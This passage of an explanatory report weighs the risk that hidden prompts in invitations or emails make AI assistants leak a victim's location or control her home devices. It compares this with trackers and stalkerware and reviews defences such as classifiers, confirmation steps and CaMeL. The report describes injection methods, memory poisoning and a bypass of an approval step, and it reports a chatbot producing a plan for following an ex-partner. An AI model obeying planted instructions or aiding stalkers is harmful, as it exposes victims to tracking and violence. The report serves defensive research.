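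There is less information on stalkerware, which is software that secretly reports a phone's activity to someone else. The security company Kaspersky found it on the devices of 31,031 of its users in 2023. Most people don't use Kaspersky's products, so the worldwide total must be higher, but nobody can say by how much. The US survey has no separate figure for stalkerware, because it groups monitoring software with cameras and listening devices.

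### Who buys trackers

The New South Wales Crime Commission in Australia compared police records with sales records for more than 5,500 tracking devices sold to over 3,000 customers since the start of 2023. A quarter of the buyers had a history of domestic and family violence, and 15% had a history of serious and organised crime. Both figures include the 9% who had both histories, so about 31% had at least one.

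The AAP's *Call for crackdown on trackers used to hunt DV victims* adds that 126 of the customers, about 4%, were subject to an apprehended violence order, a court order that protects someone from them. Some domestic violence offenders had bought several devices.

A police record doesn't show what a person did with a tracker, and some of these buyers may have wanted to protect a car from theft. But many abusers have no record. Only 29% of the victims in the US survey had reported the stalking to police.

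A GPS tracker works out its own position from satellites, while Bluetooth tags such as AirTags rely on other people's phones to report their location. *A Tale of Three Location Trackers* (2025) found that the number of compatible phones nearby affected a tag's performance more than the technology inside it. In a city, a tag can show its owner roughly where someone is from hour to hour, which none of the injection demonstrations did.

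Victims can find it hard to detect a tracking tag. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) reports that people had to install Tile's app and start a scan by hand to check whether someone had planted a Tile tag on them. Few people would do this unless they already suspected they were being tracked.

### What a partner already has

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 means of abuse drawn from earlier research. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, accounts, trackers or home devices to monitor, control or harass someone, often a partner or former partner. The list includes shared cloud accounts, shared phone plans, passwords, connected cars and looking through someone's phone.

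Living together makes most of these methods possible. If Ruth's husband knows the PIN for her phone, he can open her calendar while she is in the shower and read the times, places and guest lists as well as the titles. He could also ask her assistant about her week. The calendar attack on Gemini collected only titles, so while he has the phone, an injection would take more work and give him less information.

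That changes if she leaves her partner. She may get a new phone, change her passwords and move to an address he doesn't know, but she will often keep her email address and phone number because her bank, her doctor and her friends all use them. He needs only one of these to send her a hidden prompt, and he doesn't need access to her devices. Hidden prompts would therefore be most useful to an ex-partner who has lost every other way of following her.

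Separation is also a dangerous time. In the US survey, 3.8% of separated people had been stalked in the previous year, the highest rate for any marital status, compared with 0.8% of married people. The figure includes stalking by people other than the spouse, so it doesn't show how often the spouse was responsible.

He may still find a way in after a separation. AIHW notes that when former partners share the care of a child, one of them may use a handover to plant or check a tracking device, or to get the child to reveal a password. A phone plan may also stay in his name for months. An injection becomes attractive only once he has lost these other ways in, and it can work only if Ruth uses an assistant that is vulnerable to it.

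A boss or a former friend is unlikely to know her PIN, so hidden prompts would add more to what they can already do.

### Cases in which location data came before violence

In a recent case in New South Wales, a man tracked his wife by GPS for weeks before shooting her and then himself. Authorities described the tracking as part of a pattern of control meant to stop her leaving, according to RFID Roundup's *NSW to criminalise secret GPS tracking after misuse in domestic violence cases* (2026). His children and a neighbour knew about the tracking, but his wife did not. *NSW to criminalise secret GPS tracking after report highlighting number of devices* (2026) says the state's stalking law might not have covered what he did because she hadn't found out.

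In May 2026 the state government introduced a bill to close that gap. The NSW Government's *Minns Labor Government cracking down on domestic violence offenders and organised criminals* says it will be an offence to monitor someone covertly even if the victim is unaware of it. Such a law could also matter for prompt injections, since the victim might not notice a successful one.

The tracker clearly helped this man watch his wife, but he may not have needed it to find her on the day he killed her, because a husband usually has other ways of knowing where his wife is. AIHW reports a study of killings by partners in which 42% of the women killed had been stalked by the man who killed them. Most stalking doesn't end in murder, and the figure doesn't separate electronic tracking from following someone on foot. Still, the figure does make secret tracking by a partner a serious warning sign.

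Criminal gangs use location data more directly. The NSW Crime Commission's *Project Hakea* describes networks that use trackers to "monitor, locate, and ultimately attack their rivals", and links the devices to murders, kidnappings and violent drug thefts. Location mattered more in these crimes because the attackers needed to find people who were trying not to be found.

A stalker can find a victim with just a purchased address. In 1999 Liam Youens, who had been obsessed with Amy Boyer for years, paid an internet information broker called Docusearch to find out where she worked. He drove to her workplace in New Hampshire, shot her as she left, and killed himself. When her family sued, the state's supreme court said that a subcontractor for the broker had phoned Boyer and tricked her into revealing the information. An injection that returned the name of a workplace from someone's calendar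 would give a stalker the same information.

In June 2025, a gunman shot two Minnesota state legislators and their spouses, killing Melissa Hortman and her husband. Investigators found notebooks belonging to the suspect that listed people-search websites, which sell or give away home addresses. The notebooks suggest that searching these sites was part of the preparation, but politicians' addresses are often easy to find elsewhere, so the gunman might have found them without the sites.

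Robbers who target cryptocurrency holders have to learn who has the money as well as where they live. In April 2023 robbers forced their way into the home of an older couple in Durham, North Carolina, and made the husband transfer his cryptocurrency. According to US prosecutors, the gang had broken into email accounts and watched the home beforehand. Of these cases, this is the closest to what a prompt injection can do, since researchers have made assistants leak the contents of emails. But the gang still had to watch the house, because access to email could not replace that.

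It can be hard to trace an attack to a leaked address. In 2020 criminals published the names and postal addresses of about 272,000 customers of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, and some customers then received emails threatening to come to their homes. In January 2025 kidnappers seized one of Ledger's founders, David Balland, at his home in France and cut off one of his fingers. His case is poor evidence that the customer leak led to violence, because he was already well known in the industry.

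Criminals have used information from trackers, purchased addresses and stolen email to harm people. Replacing any of these with a hidden prompt remains hypothetical.

### How burglars choose a home

Most burglars seem to do much less research than a hidden prompt would require. *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective* (Kuhns, Blevins and Lee, 2012) reports a survey of 422 people imprisoned for burglary in the US. Of these, 12% said they typically planned their burglaries in advance, while 41% said they usually acted on the spur of the moment. About 83% said they would try to find out whether a home had an alarm, and 60% said they would look for another target if it did.

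Burglars in prison are the ones who got caught, so careful planners may be under-represented among them. Even so, a burglar who picks a house while walking past it has no use for the owner's email address. Burglars do care whether anyone is home, but they can often judge that from the street, for example by looking for a car outside.

A burglar who knows the victim, like the former friend in the open-window example, may not need a hidden prompt to know when the house is empty. Catalano (2010), in *Victimization During Household Burglary*, found that someone was at home in about 28% of US burglaries, and that the victim knew the offender in 65% of the burglaries that turned violent.

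There is little evidence that burglars use online information. *Cybercasing the Joint* (Friedland and Sommer, 2010) showed that location data in public posts and videos could identify homes whose owners were probably away, but it didn't study any burglaries. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many burglars choose homes this way or use data from smart devices. A hidden prompt that checks whether a house is empty would give burglars information they want, but most appear to manage without it.

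### When the stalker is the chatbot's own user

In October 2026, Mehrotra reported in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers* on a danger that sounds similar to prompt injection. The report is almost certainly based on the study by Prakash and colleagues, because both cover the same chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two services for victims of partner abuse, Aimee and Ruth.

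Prakash and colleagues, who presented the work at the USENIX Security conference, mainly studied how well chatbots help victims. They collected real questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora. Some seemed to come from would-be abusers, such as a request for spyware that worked on a particular iPhone. All four chatbots could assist such people, and the two specialist services answered two-thirds of these questions.

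The "manipulative" questions were mostly ordinary forum posts, with no special trick to get past a refusal. However, the researchers' prompt for GPT-4o and Claude introduced the person asking as a victim of abuse, which may have made refusals less likely. The two-thirds figure may also rest on very few answers. The researchers checked each specialist service's responses to 49 questions by hand, and only six of those questions were suspicious. If the figure comes from that sample, it means four answers out of six. The two general-purpose models are also old by now.

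The stronger finding is that experts judged 86% of the answers to victims' genuine requests for help inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. The university's announcement, NYU Tandon's *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*, puts this finding in its title and leaves out the stalkers.

Other evidence that chatbots help stalkers is more worrying. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports that journalists got Grok to produce a detailed plan for following an ex-partner. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, also obtained harmful advice when it tested chatbots. In one American case, a former friend of the victim set up chatbots that posed as her and invited men to her home. Strangers pulled into her driveway, and a court convicted the offender of stalking and harassment.

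The former friend already knew where the victim lived and used the chatbots to spread the address. Nobody injected a prompt into the victim's own assistant. In all these cases the abuser is the chatbot's user, and the company can try to train the model to refuse the abuser's requests. In an injection the user is the victim, so even a model that refused every stalker's question would not protect her.

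Researchers who study chatbots have paid little attention to either problem. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls.

### The hidden prompt compared with other means

The table compares what someone trying to find Ruth could get from each method. The entries are rough judgements. The last row describes what researchers have shown, because no offender is known to have used that method this way.

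| Means | Cost | Precision | How long it works | Access needed | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account or known password | Usually none | Full calendar entries, and sometimes the phone's position | Until she ends the sharing or changes the password | An account or password | Low while sharing seems normal |
| Tracker | Low | Often good enough to find a car or building | Days to months | Her car or belongings | Moderate; she may find it or get a warning |
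| Stalkerware | Moderate | The phone's own position | Until she removes it or replaces the phone | Usually her unlocked phone | Low without a check of the phone |
| Information broker | Low | A home or work address | Until she moves or changes jobs | Her name | Low |
| Following her or asking friends | Time | Where she is, or where friends think she is | As long as the effort continues | None | High |
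| Hidden prompt | Very low | From a named clinic to an area many kilometres wide | Usually one theft | Her email address or number, and a vulnerable assistant | Moderate; the message stays under the sender's name |

Unlike a tracker, the hidden prompt doesn't require the sender to go near Ruth or her belongings, and a stolen calendar entry can show where she will be. A shared calendar has the same advantages and is more reliable and detailed.

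A hidden prompt's main weakness is that it depends on what Ruth asks her assistant and whether the vendor has fixed the flaw, while a tracker works whatever she does. A determined stalker who failed with it would probably go back to something simpler.

If the attack worked, the first sign might be that someone knew more about the victim than they should. Prakash and colleagues explain that clinics for victims of this kind of abuse treat an abuser's unusually detailed knowledge of someone's phone activity as a possible sign of spyware. The chatbots they tested never mentioned this sign. An abuser could also get such knowledge from a shared account or, in principle, from an injection, so a victim whose phone has no spyware should still check who can see her calendar.

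## How likely the attack is and whether it has been used

Nassi and colleagues rate their attack for geolocating a Gemini user as "very likely". The rating measures how easy the attack is, not how often people try it. There appears to be no public record of anyone using a hidden prompt to find, follow or burgle a real victim.

### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated the likelihood and impact of each of their fourteen scenarios using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber threats to vehicles. Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest).

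| Factor | What scores 3 | What scores 0 | Geolocation | Geolocation with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or smartphone | Tools that only specialised attackers own, such as the spyware Pegasus | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | A basic understanding of computers | A team of data scientists | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | How the assistant works internally | 2 | 0 |
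| Preparation time | Less than a day | Up to a year | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | None | Extensive help from the victim | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 2.5 | 1.17 |

Geolocation falls short of full marks because the attacker needs roughly the skills of a computing graduate, has to know the victim's email address, and must wait for the victim to do something routine, such as asking about upcoming events. The average is:

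(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

The scale has five bands, each 0.6 wide, from "very unlikely" (an average below 0.6) to "very likely" (2.4 or more). Geolocation's average puts it in the top band, which matches the paper's summary table.

For impact, Nassi and colleagues rate the financial, operational, safety and privacy harm separately and keep only the worst rating. A serious loss of privacy therefore counts in full even if it costs the victim no money. The worst rating for geolocation is "moderate". A matrix then combines likelihood and impact:

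| | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

A "very likely" attack with a "moderate" impact is a High risk.

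Nassi and colleagues then scored the attack again on the assumption that the assistant had a set of defences they recommend. They reckoned that an attacker would now need advanced AI skills, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of work:

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

At 1.17, the attack is rated "unlikely" and the risk drops to Low, but that is only just under the cut-off of 1.2. Raising any one of the six scores by one point, except window of opportunity, which is already at the maximum, would give 1.33, making the attack "moderately likely" and the risk Medium. The scores are estimates, and the researchers didn't build an assistant with all these defences and try to break into it.

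SafeBreach's notification attack suggests that the estimates may understate the risk. Its researcher got past the defences Google had added without inside knowledge of them. If such an attack needs only a phone and a way to message the victim, the equipment score rises back to 3 and the knowledge score to 2. Even with the other scores unchanged, the average is then 11/6, or 1.83, which is "likely", and geolocation is a High risk again. This doesn't refute the estimate by Nassi and colleagues, because Google may not have deployed everything they had in mind, but it shows how much the result depends on guesses about what an attacker will need.

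### What the score can't measure

How often people carry out an attack also depends on whether they want to and whether they have an easier way to get the same thing, and the method has no factor for either. For example, throwing a brick through a neighbour's window would score close to 3 on this scale because it takes no skill or preparation and the neighbour doesn't have to do anything, but most people never do it.

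The assessment also assumes that the victim already uses Gemini for email, meetings and home appliances. Opening a window is therefore a Critical risk on this scale, even though few people own a window that Gemini could open.

Another problem is that averaging lets easy requirements cancel out an impossible one. Suppose an attack requires Google's confidential code but is otherwise as simple as can be. It would score 0 for knowledge and 3 for everything else. The average is 2.5, the same as for geolocation, so the method would rate the attack "very likely" although almost nobody could do it.

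The published results also contain some slips. The paper's text rates the impact of disinformation as "minor", which should make it a Medium risk, but the summary table lists the impact as "negligible", which makes the risk Low.

The headline figure is slightly wrong too. Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats are High or above, but they list ten out of fourteen, which is 71%. The summary table has two entries for live video, one for the Gemini mobile app and one for Google Assistant. Counting these separately gives eleven out of fifteen, or 73%, which is probably where the figure comes from, though the paper doesn't explain it. Of the eleven scenarios the researchers demonstrated themselves, eight are High or above, which is also 73%.

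The ten include phishing and a self-spreading attack, neither of which the researchers carried out. This matters more than the two percentage points, which make little difference.

### "Theoretical" and "practical"

The paper's title calls the attacks "practical". Google's reply, which the researchers printed at the company's request, calls them "theoretical".

Google's word wrongly describes most of the experiments, which ran on the live product. In the same reply, Google describes a "high-priority effort" to fix the problems and says it reran the researchers' prompts to check the fixes, which suggests that it treated the problems as real. The word is fair if it means that the researchers attacked only themselves, and it is fair for the self-spreading attack, which they only inferred.

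Nassi and colleagues use "practical" to mean that someone with a laptop and modest skills could carry out the attack. They don't claim that criminals already do. Their introduction lists the "minimal occurrences of such attacks in the wild" among the reasons people underrate the risk. But they call their score "Likelihood/Practicality", as if the two were the same, and a reader who sees "very likely" in a risk table will naturally take it as a forecast.

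On this evidence, Ruth's husband could have used an invitation to find at least the approximate location of her phone in early 2025, but nobody has reported a husband doing this.

### Thirty-six attacks, mostly by researchers

Brodt and colleagues analysed thirty-six studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They divided an attack into seven stages, from getting an instruction into the model's context to achieving the attacker's final aim, and recorded which stages each attack went through.

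The paper's totals for attacks with four or more stages don't agree. The abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15, while the breakdown by year adds up to 22: none of the 3 attacks from 2023, 7 of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The breakdown is the best guide because it shows where the numbers come from. The introduction's 15 seems to count only the last period. No attack had more than five stages.

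Brodt and colleagues conclude that the threat is "not merely theoretical", and the attacks did work on real products. But most of the entries appear to be demonstrations by researchers, so the rise from 2023 to 2026 shows that researchers have learned to do more. It can't show how many criminals have used such attacks.

In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. Freysa was a game that invited the public to try this, and the winner typed messages directly to the agent, so nobody used another person's assistant against them.

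The most common aim in the survey is stealing data. Only one of the thirty-six entries, the calendar study itself, involves watching someone through a camera or controlling devices in their home.

### What strangers have planted on the web

Nassi and colleagues expect attackers to start leaving hidden prompts where anyone's assistant might encounter them, for example in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps. Several research teams have searched public web pages for prompt injections of any kind and found many.

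Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an archive from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases that suggest a prompt injection. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. After checking the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject, they confirmed 15,387 injections. In the archive alone, roughly one address in 124,000 had at least one.

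Most of these injections are meant to annoy or deter, and none of the categories involves finding a person. The largest group, with 8,894 injections, is meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce useless output such as random numbers. Another 4,093 are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 are meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 are meant to steal data, and nine of those target only the AI system's own standing instructions.

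The injections rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise 100 pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. Someone who tailored a message to one assistant, as the calendar researchers did, could expect to succeed much more often.

A similar search by Google, published in April 2026, found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and notes meant to help AI agents or keep them away. A few injections were clumsy attempts to steal data. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

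Google also found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It doesn't give the numbers behind the percentage, so the rise could be from a very small base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of real injections in the same week.

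Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarmed. In *Fooling AI Agents*, it argues that attackers are now "actively" using injection as a weapon. Its main example is a scam page for "military glasses" that contains hidden instructions for an AI ad checker to approve it. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this trick fooling an ad checker in real use, and it describes most earlier finds, such as "hire me" prompts in CVs, as low-impact.

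The clearest real use against ordinary people's assistants is marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source. TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise* reports more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies.

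The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in its incident register, instead gives the number of companies as more than 50. The summary is AI-generated and seems to have confused the number of prompts with the number of companies that wrote them.

These buttons are designed to change the same saved memory in which SafeBreach planted a false name, and the companies used them on people without their consent. Microsoft calls them attempts and says their success varies between assistants. A jealous partner could in principle send a link that works the same way, but nobody has reported one.

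### What security companies find in email

Hidden prompts in email are closer to the attack on Ruth than those on public web pages. In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a search of its business customers' email for invisible characters like those vict0ni had used in calendar events. The first version of the search kept matching messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters.

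With the flags excluded, Microsoft's count of matches jumped from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages that Microsoft sampled were phishing emails about business loans, and the sender had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" to get them past spam filters. They contained no instructions for an AI. The campaign accounted for about 96% of the matches. The rest came mainly from email security systems and personal mailbox providers.

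Some phishing emails contain injections, but these usually target the software that screens the email. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, sees are attempts to make an AI scanner classify a message as safe. In the campaign they describe, a fake shared document leads to a page that steals passwords, and text further down is meant to distract the scanner from the link.

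TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* covers a similar phishing email, but the analyst who examined it couldn't be sure the odd text was meant as an injection.

These senders want a password, and they use the injection only to get their email delivered. If Ruth received one of these emails, she could be harmed by clicking the link herself, even if her assistant did nothing.

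### Why a real case could go unnoticed

None of these searches was likely to find a message from Ruth's husband. The web surveys covered public pages, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that their method misses pages behind a login, text in other languages and wording they hadn't thought of. Microsoft noticed the loan emails because the number of matches rose about sixtyfold overnight, and a single message would not have stood out.

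Dedicated screening is also new. Microsoft (2026) began blocking prompt injections in email in July, but only for customers on certain business plans. A message from a partner is more likely to go to a personal mailbox than to one on those plans.

Incident registers can include a case only after someone has recognised it. The OECD's register is compiled from news articles, so the case also has to reach the press. Before that, the victim would have to suspect the assistant, keep the message and find an investigator who knew what to look for, and most stalking victims don't go to the police.

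Showing that the attack is rare would require checking many cases. If investigators examine *n* randomly chosen cases and find no example of it, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. If a support service examined the phones and accounts of 1,000 randomly chosen stalking victims and found no planted instructions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 10,000 of the 3.4 million people stalked in the United States in 2019. Nobody seems to have published a check of this kind.

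The absence of known cases is better evidence against mass attacks than against targeted ones. Sending the same hidden prompt to thousands of people would give researchers and email providers many chances to notice it, and they have already noticed scams and marketing tricks that use prompt injection. If criminals were collecting people's whereabouts in bulk this way, somebody would probably have found an example by now.

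A partner who sends one message with a hidden prompt leaves almost no evidence. This kind of attack is probably rare too, but that estimate is based on the existence of easier and more reliable methods, such as a shared password or a tracker in the car, rather than on any search for cases.

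## What stops the attack, step by step

Ruth would have to suspect a message before she could do anything about it, so most of her protection has to come from the company that makes her assistant. The company can intervene when the message arrives, when the model reads it, when the model picks a tool, or just before the tool runs. Nearly all of these defences make the assistant slower, more annoying or less useful.

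### Google's two rounds of fixes

Nassi and colleagues reported the calendar attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and met its staff online on 6 March. Google asked for 90 days to develop defences and had them in place before the researchers published in August. Gemini then needed the user's explicit approval for risky actions that involved email, calendar or file data, crossed from one app to another, or controlled a device. Google also tightened its link checks and deployed a classifier, software trained to recognise injected instructions.

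SafeBreach had already found a way around the new approval step when it reported its notification attack on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to the classifier had stopped the attack.

The second fix may not have removed the flaw, which was in how Gemini determined whether a user had agreed to something. SafeBreach reports only better detection of the injected text. It still considers the design flawed because one model handles both the instructions from Google's software and the conversation with the user. If Google hasn't changed the approval step, an injection that the classifier misses could exploit the same flaw.

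Google uses several defences so that if one fails, another can still stop the attack. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* lists five: classifiers, security reminders to the model, removal of suspicious links, user confirmation, and notices telling users that Gemini has blocked something. According to Nassi and colleagues, these defences were either ineffective or not yet deployed at the time of their tests.

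### Catching the message early

The earliest defence is to limit who can put text where the assistant will read it, as Google Calendar's stricter invitation settings do. These settings have a small drawback, since an invitation from a new dentist may stay in Ruth's inbox until she responds. They also do little against a husband who is already in her contacts.

A classifier works whoever the sender is, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and Ruth receives 50 messages a day. Over a year, the number of false alarms would be:

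50 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 18

These figures are invented, but the problem is general. Most people will never receive a hidden prompt, so for them every alarm is false. If the assistant silently skips flagged messages, Ruth may miss a real appointment. If it warns her each time, she'll probably learn to ignore the warnings, even correct ones.

Nassi and colleagues also suggest simple rules that don't use machine learning, such as a list of offensive words the assistant shouldn't say, or a check for the symbol that calls up another component. Such rules take little computation and are predictable, but they catch only what their writers thought of, and an attacker who works out a rule can word a prompt to avoid it.

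Companies also train the model to ignore instructions in other people's text, which Google DeepMind (2025) calls "model hardening". Google used an automated attacker to write injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic situations, then trained Gemini to carry on with the user's request. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-Red, a model it built to attack its other models, and used as much computing power on it as on some of its largest comparable training runs. Google DeepMind reports no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. Hardening makes a successful injection less likely but doesn't rule it out.

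### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

The next chance to stop the attack comes after the model has read the instruction and before it calls a tool. Nassi and colleagues recommend that each component of an assistant keep its own context and pass only its output to the central model. Gemini already worked roughly this way during the calendar study, but the planted instruction reached the central model in the calendar component's output, so isolation alone would not have stopped the attack.

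Mobile-Use, one of the phone-operating systems that Deivasigamani and colleagues tested, also divides its work among specialised components, but this didn't reliably protect it. The researchers want stricter rules that make the assistant track which app each piece of text came from and take only the actions the user's original request requires. An assistant asked to summarise Ruth's day would then have no reason to open her phone's settings.

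Another defence limits chains of actions. Nassi and colleagues propose that a component that has already used one tool should need the user's approval to use another for the same request. A second rule prevents the assistant from starting other components once it has read outside data.

The second rule's protection depends on how long it lasts. If it ends with the request, a delayed activation attack can take effect afterward. If it lasts for the whole conversation, it blocks that attack, but Ruth needs an extra approval or a new conversation to turn on the heating after asking about lunch. Many people make requests like these together in the morning, so a company will be tempted to choose the shorter limit.

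Nassi and colleagues also suggest running a request twice, with and without the outside data, and checking with the user when the outcomes differ. If Ruth asks what is on today and only the run that includes her invitations tries to open a window, something is wrong. But this roughly doubles the computing needed, and sometimes the data should change the outcome. If Ruth asks the assistant to turn on the heating when her last meeting ends early, the two runs should differ, and the assistant would check with her needlessly.

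### Checking links and location access

Link checks are meant to stop data from leaving and to keep the assistant from opening a dangerous page. According to SafeBreach, Gemini checked a site's reputation and, after the calendar study, also seemed to refuse any address with parameters. Parameters are extra pieces of information after a question mark in an address, and they are a common way to pass data to a website. The calendar attack put the stolen event titles in a different part of the address, so it isn't clear whether this rule would have stopped it. The rule would also block many legitimate links that have parameters, such as a link to a particular hotel booking.

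A site's good reputation was a weak guarantee of safety, because a trusted address can redirect elsewhere. A better check would follow the link to its final destination and require separate approval before opening another app, such as Zoom. Even that wouldn't hide Ruth's IP address from an ordinary website she had agreed to open.

Giving the assistant only an approximate location costs Ruth accurate walking directions, and it does nothing to hide the clinic named in her calendar.

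### Making a "yes" mean something

User confirmation should be a strong defence because it applies even when every filter has failed, but SafeBreach's attack got a user to approve actions they were not aware of.

An assistant shouldn't treat an ordinary "yes" in conversation as permission, because an attacker who controls what the assistant says also controls the question the user is answering. Separate software should request approval instead. It should look at the tool call itself and name the action in plain words, such as "Open the bedroom window?", along with any reason for the request, such as an invitation from a named person. On a screen, the user could then press a button that the model can't draw or press. By voice, the user might have to say the action back instead of just agreeing.

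All of this takes time, and Ruth may not want to say "open the bedroom window" twice every morning. People also get used to approving things. To ask fewer questions, a company could have the assistant ask only when outside text has entered the conversation, though for an assistant that reads email this may be most of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives indirect evidence on how much user confirmation can help against injection. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace apps, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted harmful outcomes with and without a written policy telling the model when to stop and ask the user. The evidence is indirect because the tests covered harm from a model's own carelessness rather than from injection.

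| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The confirmation policy greatly reduced the older model's unauthorised transactions. It reduced data leaks less, and with Astra it made no real difference to them. A purchase is probably easier to recognise as a moment to stop and ask, while a routine action can reveal private information. If the same pattern holds for home assistants, confirmation will do more to stop an attacker from controlling Ruth's windows than from learning where she is.

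Under OpenAI's policy, the model also decides whether to ask the user. A model following a stranger's instructions may decide not to, so an assistant that controls a house needs ordinary software to enforce the rule.

### Notice and reversal afterwards

Nassi and colleagues recommend showing a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, and a notice with a way to undo the action afterwards. Someone who is driving won't see the countdown. Nassi and colleagues leave it out of their estimate of the remaining risk because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

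An undo button can reset a boiler or restore a deleted appointment, but it can't recall an event title that has reached someone else's server. A notice would still help, since a woman who learns within a minute that her assistant has sent out her diary can change her afternoon plans. To be reliable, the notice should come from outside the assistant, because an attacker who controls the assistant's answers could suppress the warning or explain it away.

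### CaMeL, a design for a model that gets fooled

The defences so far mostly try to stop the model from obeying hidden prompts, but CaMeL is designed on the assumption that it sometimes will. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, described the system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose Ruth tells an assistant built this way to send Maya the address of today's lunch, and the lunch invitation contains a hidden instruction to open a window.

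1. The first model sees Ruth's request and nothing from her calendar. It writes a short program: get today's events, find the lunch, extract the address, look up Maya in the contacts, and email her the address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. The calendar tool returns the events, including the hidden instruction.
3. A second model reads the event to extract the address. It has no tools, so even if it obeys the instruction, all it can do is return the wrong text.
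4. The software labels that text as coming from the invitation, and the label stays with it. Before sending the email, the software checks a policy on who may receive what. Maya's address came from Ruth's own contacts, so the email can go. If the recipient had come from the invitation, the software would stop it or ask Ruth.

The window stays shut because the program contains no instructions about windows. It would stay shut even if the attacker completely controlled the second model, which is a much stronger guarantee than a classifier can give.

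A hidden instruction could still make the second model return the address of a café the sender has chosen, and CaMeL would email it to Maya. The researchers don't claim to prevent attacks that only change the words in an answer. CaMeL would therefore help a lot against the boiler and Zoom attacks, but much less against a false request to meet.

The separation also has to continue from one request to the next. If the first model could read the answer that Ruth saw, a delayed instruction in that answer might influence the program the model writes when she says "thanks".

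In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. It doesn't work for some requests. If Ruth says "do whatever Maya's email asks", the first model can't write the program because it isn't allowed to read the email. Someone also has to write the policies, and Ruth would have to answer more questions if they were strict.

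Other researchers have developed the idea further. Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, labels data and uses the labels to decide which tool calls an agent may make. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, by Foerster and colleagues (2026), deals with assistants that operate a screen, which normally have to look at each screen before deciding what to do. Their planner writes the whole plan in advance, with a branch for each expected situation. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of computer use. An attacker could still alter the screen to push the assistant into the wrong branch, but couldn't add a new branch. It isn't clear whether any consumer assistant uses a design this strict.

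Meta's Rule of Two allows an unsupervised assistant at most two of three risky properties in one session. It is easier to apply because it doesn't require a new kind of assistant. An assistant that reads Ruth's invitations, knows her diary and opens links has all three properties, so the developer must remove one or have a person supervise the assistant.

Ruth would have to approve the link or start a new session that hasn't read any invitations. But the rule has a gap if the assistant has a saved memory. Text that an attacker planted there last week would enter a new session that looks clean, so the developer would have to treat saved memory as untrusted too.

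### How often injections still succeed

The newest models resist far more injections than those of early 2025, but the published figures come from very different tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI has stopped using two of its older tests because recent models score too high on them for the results to mean much.

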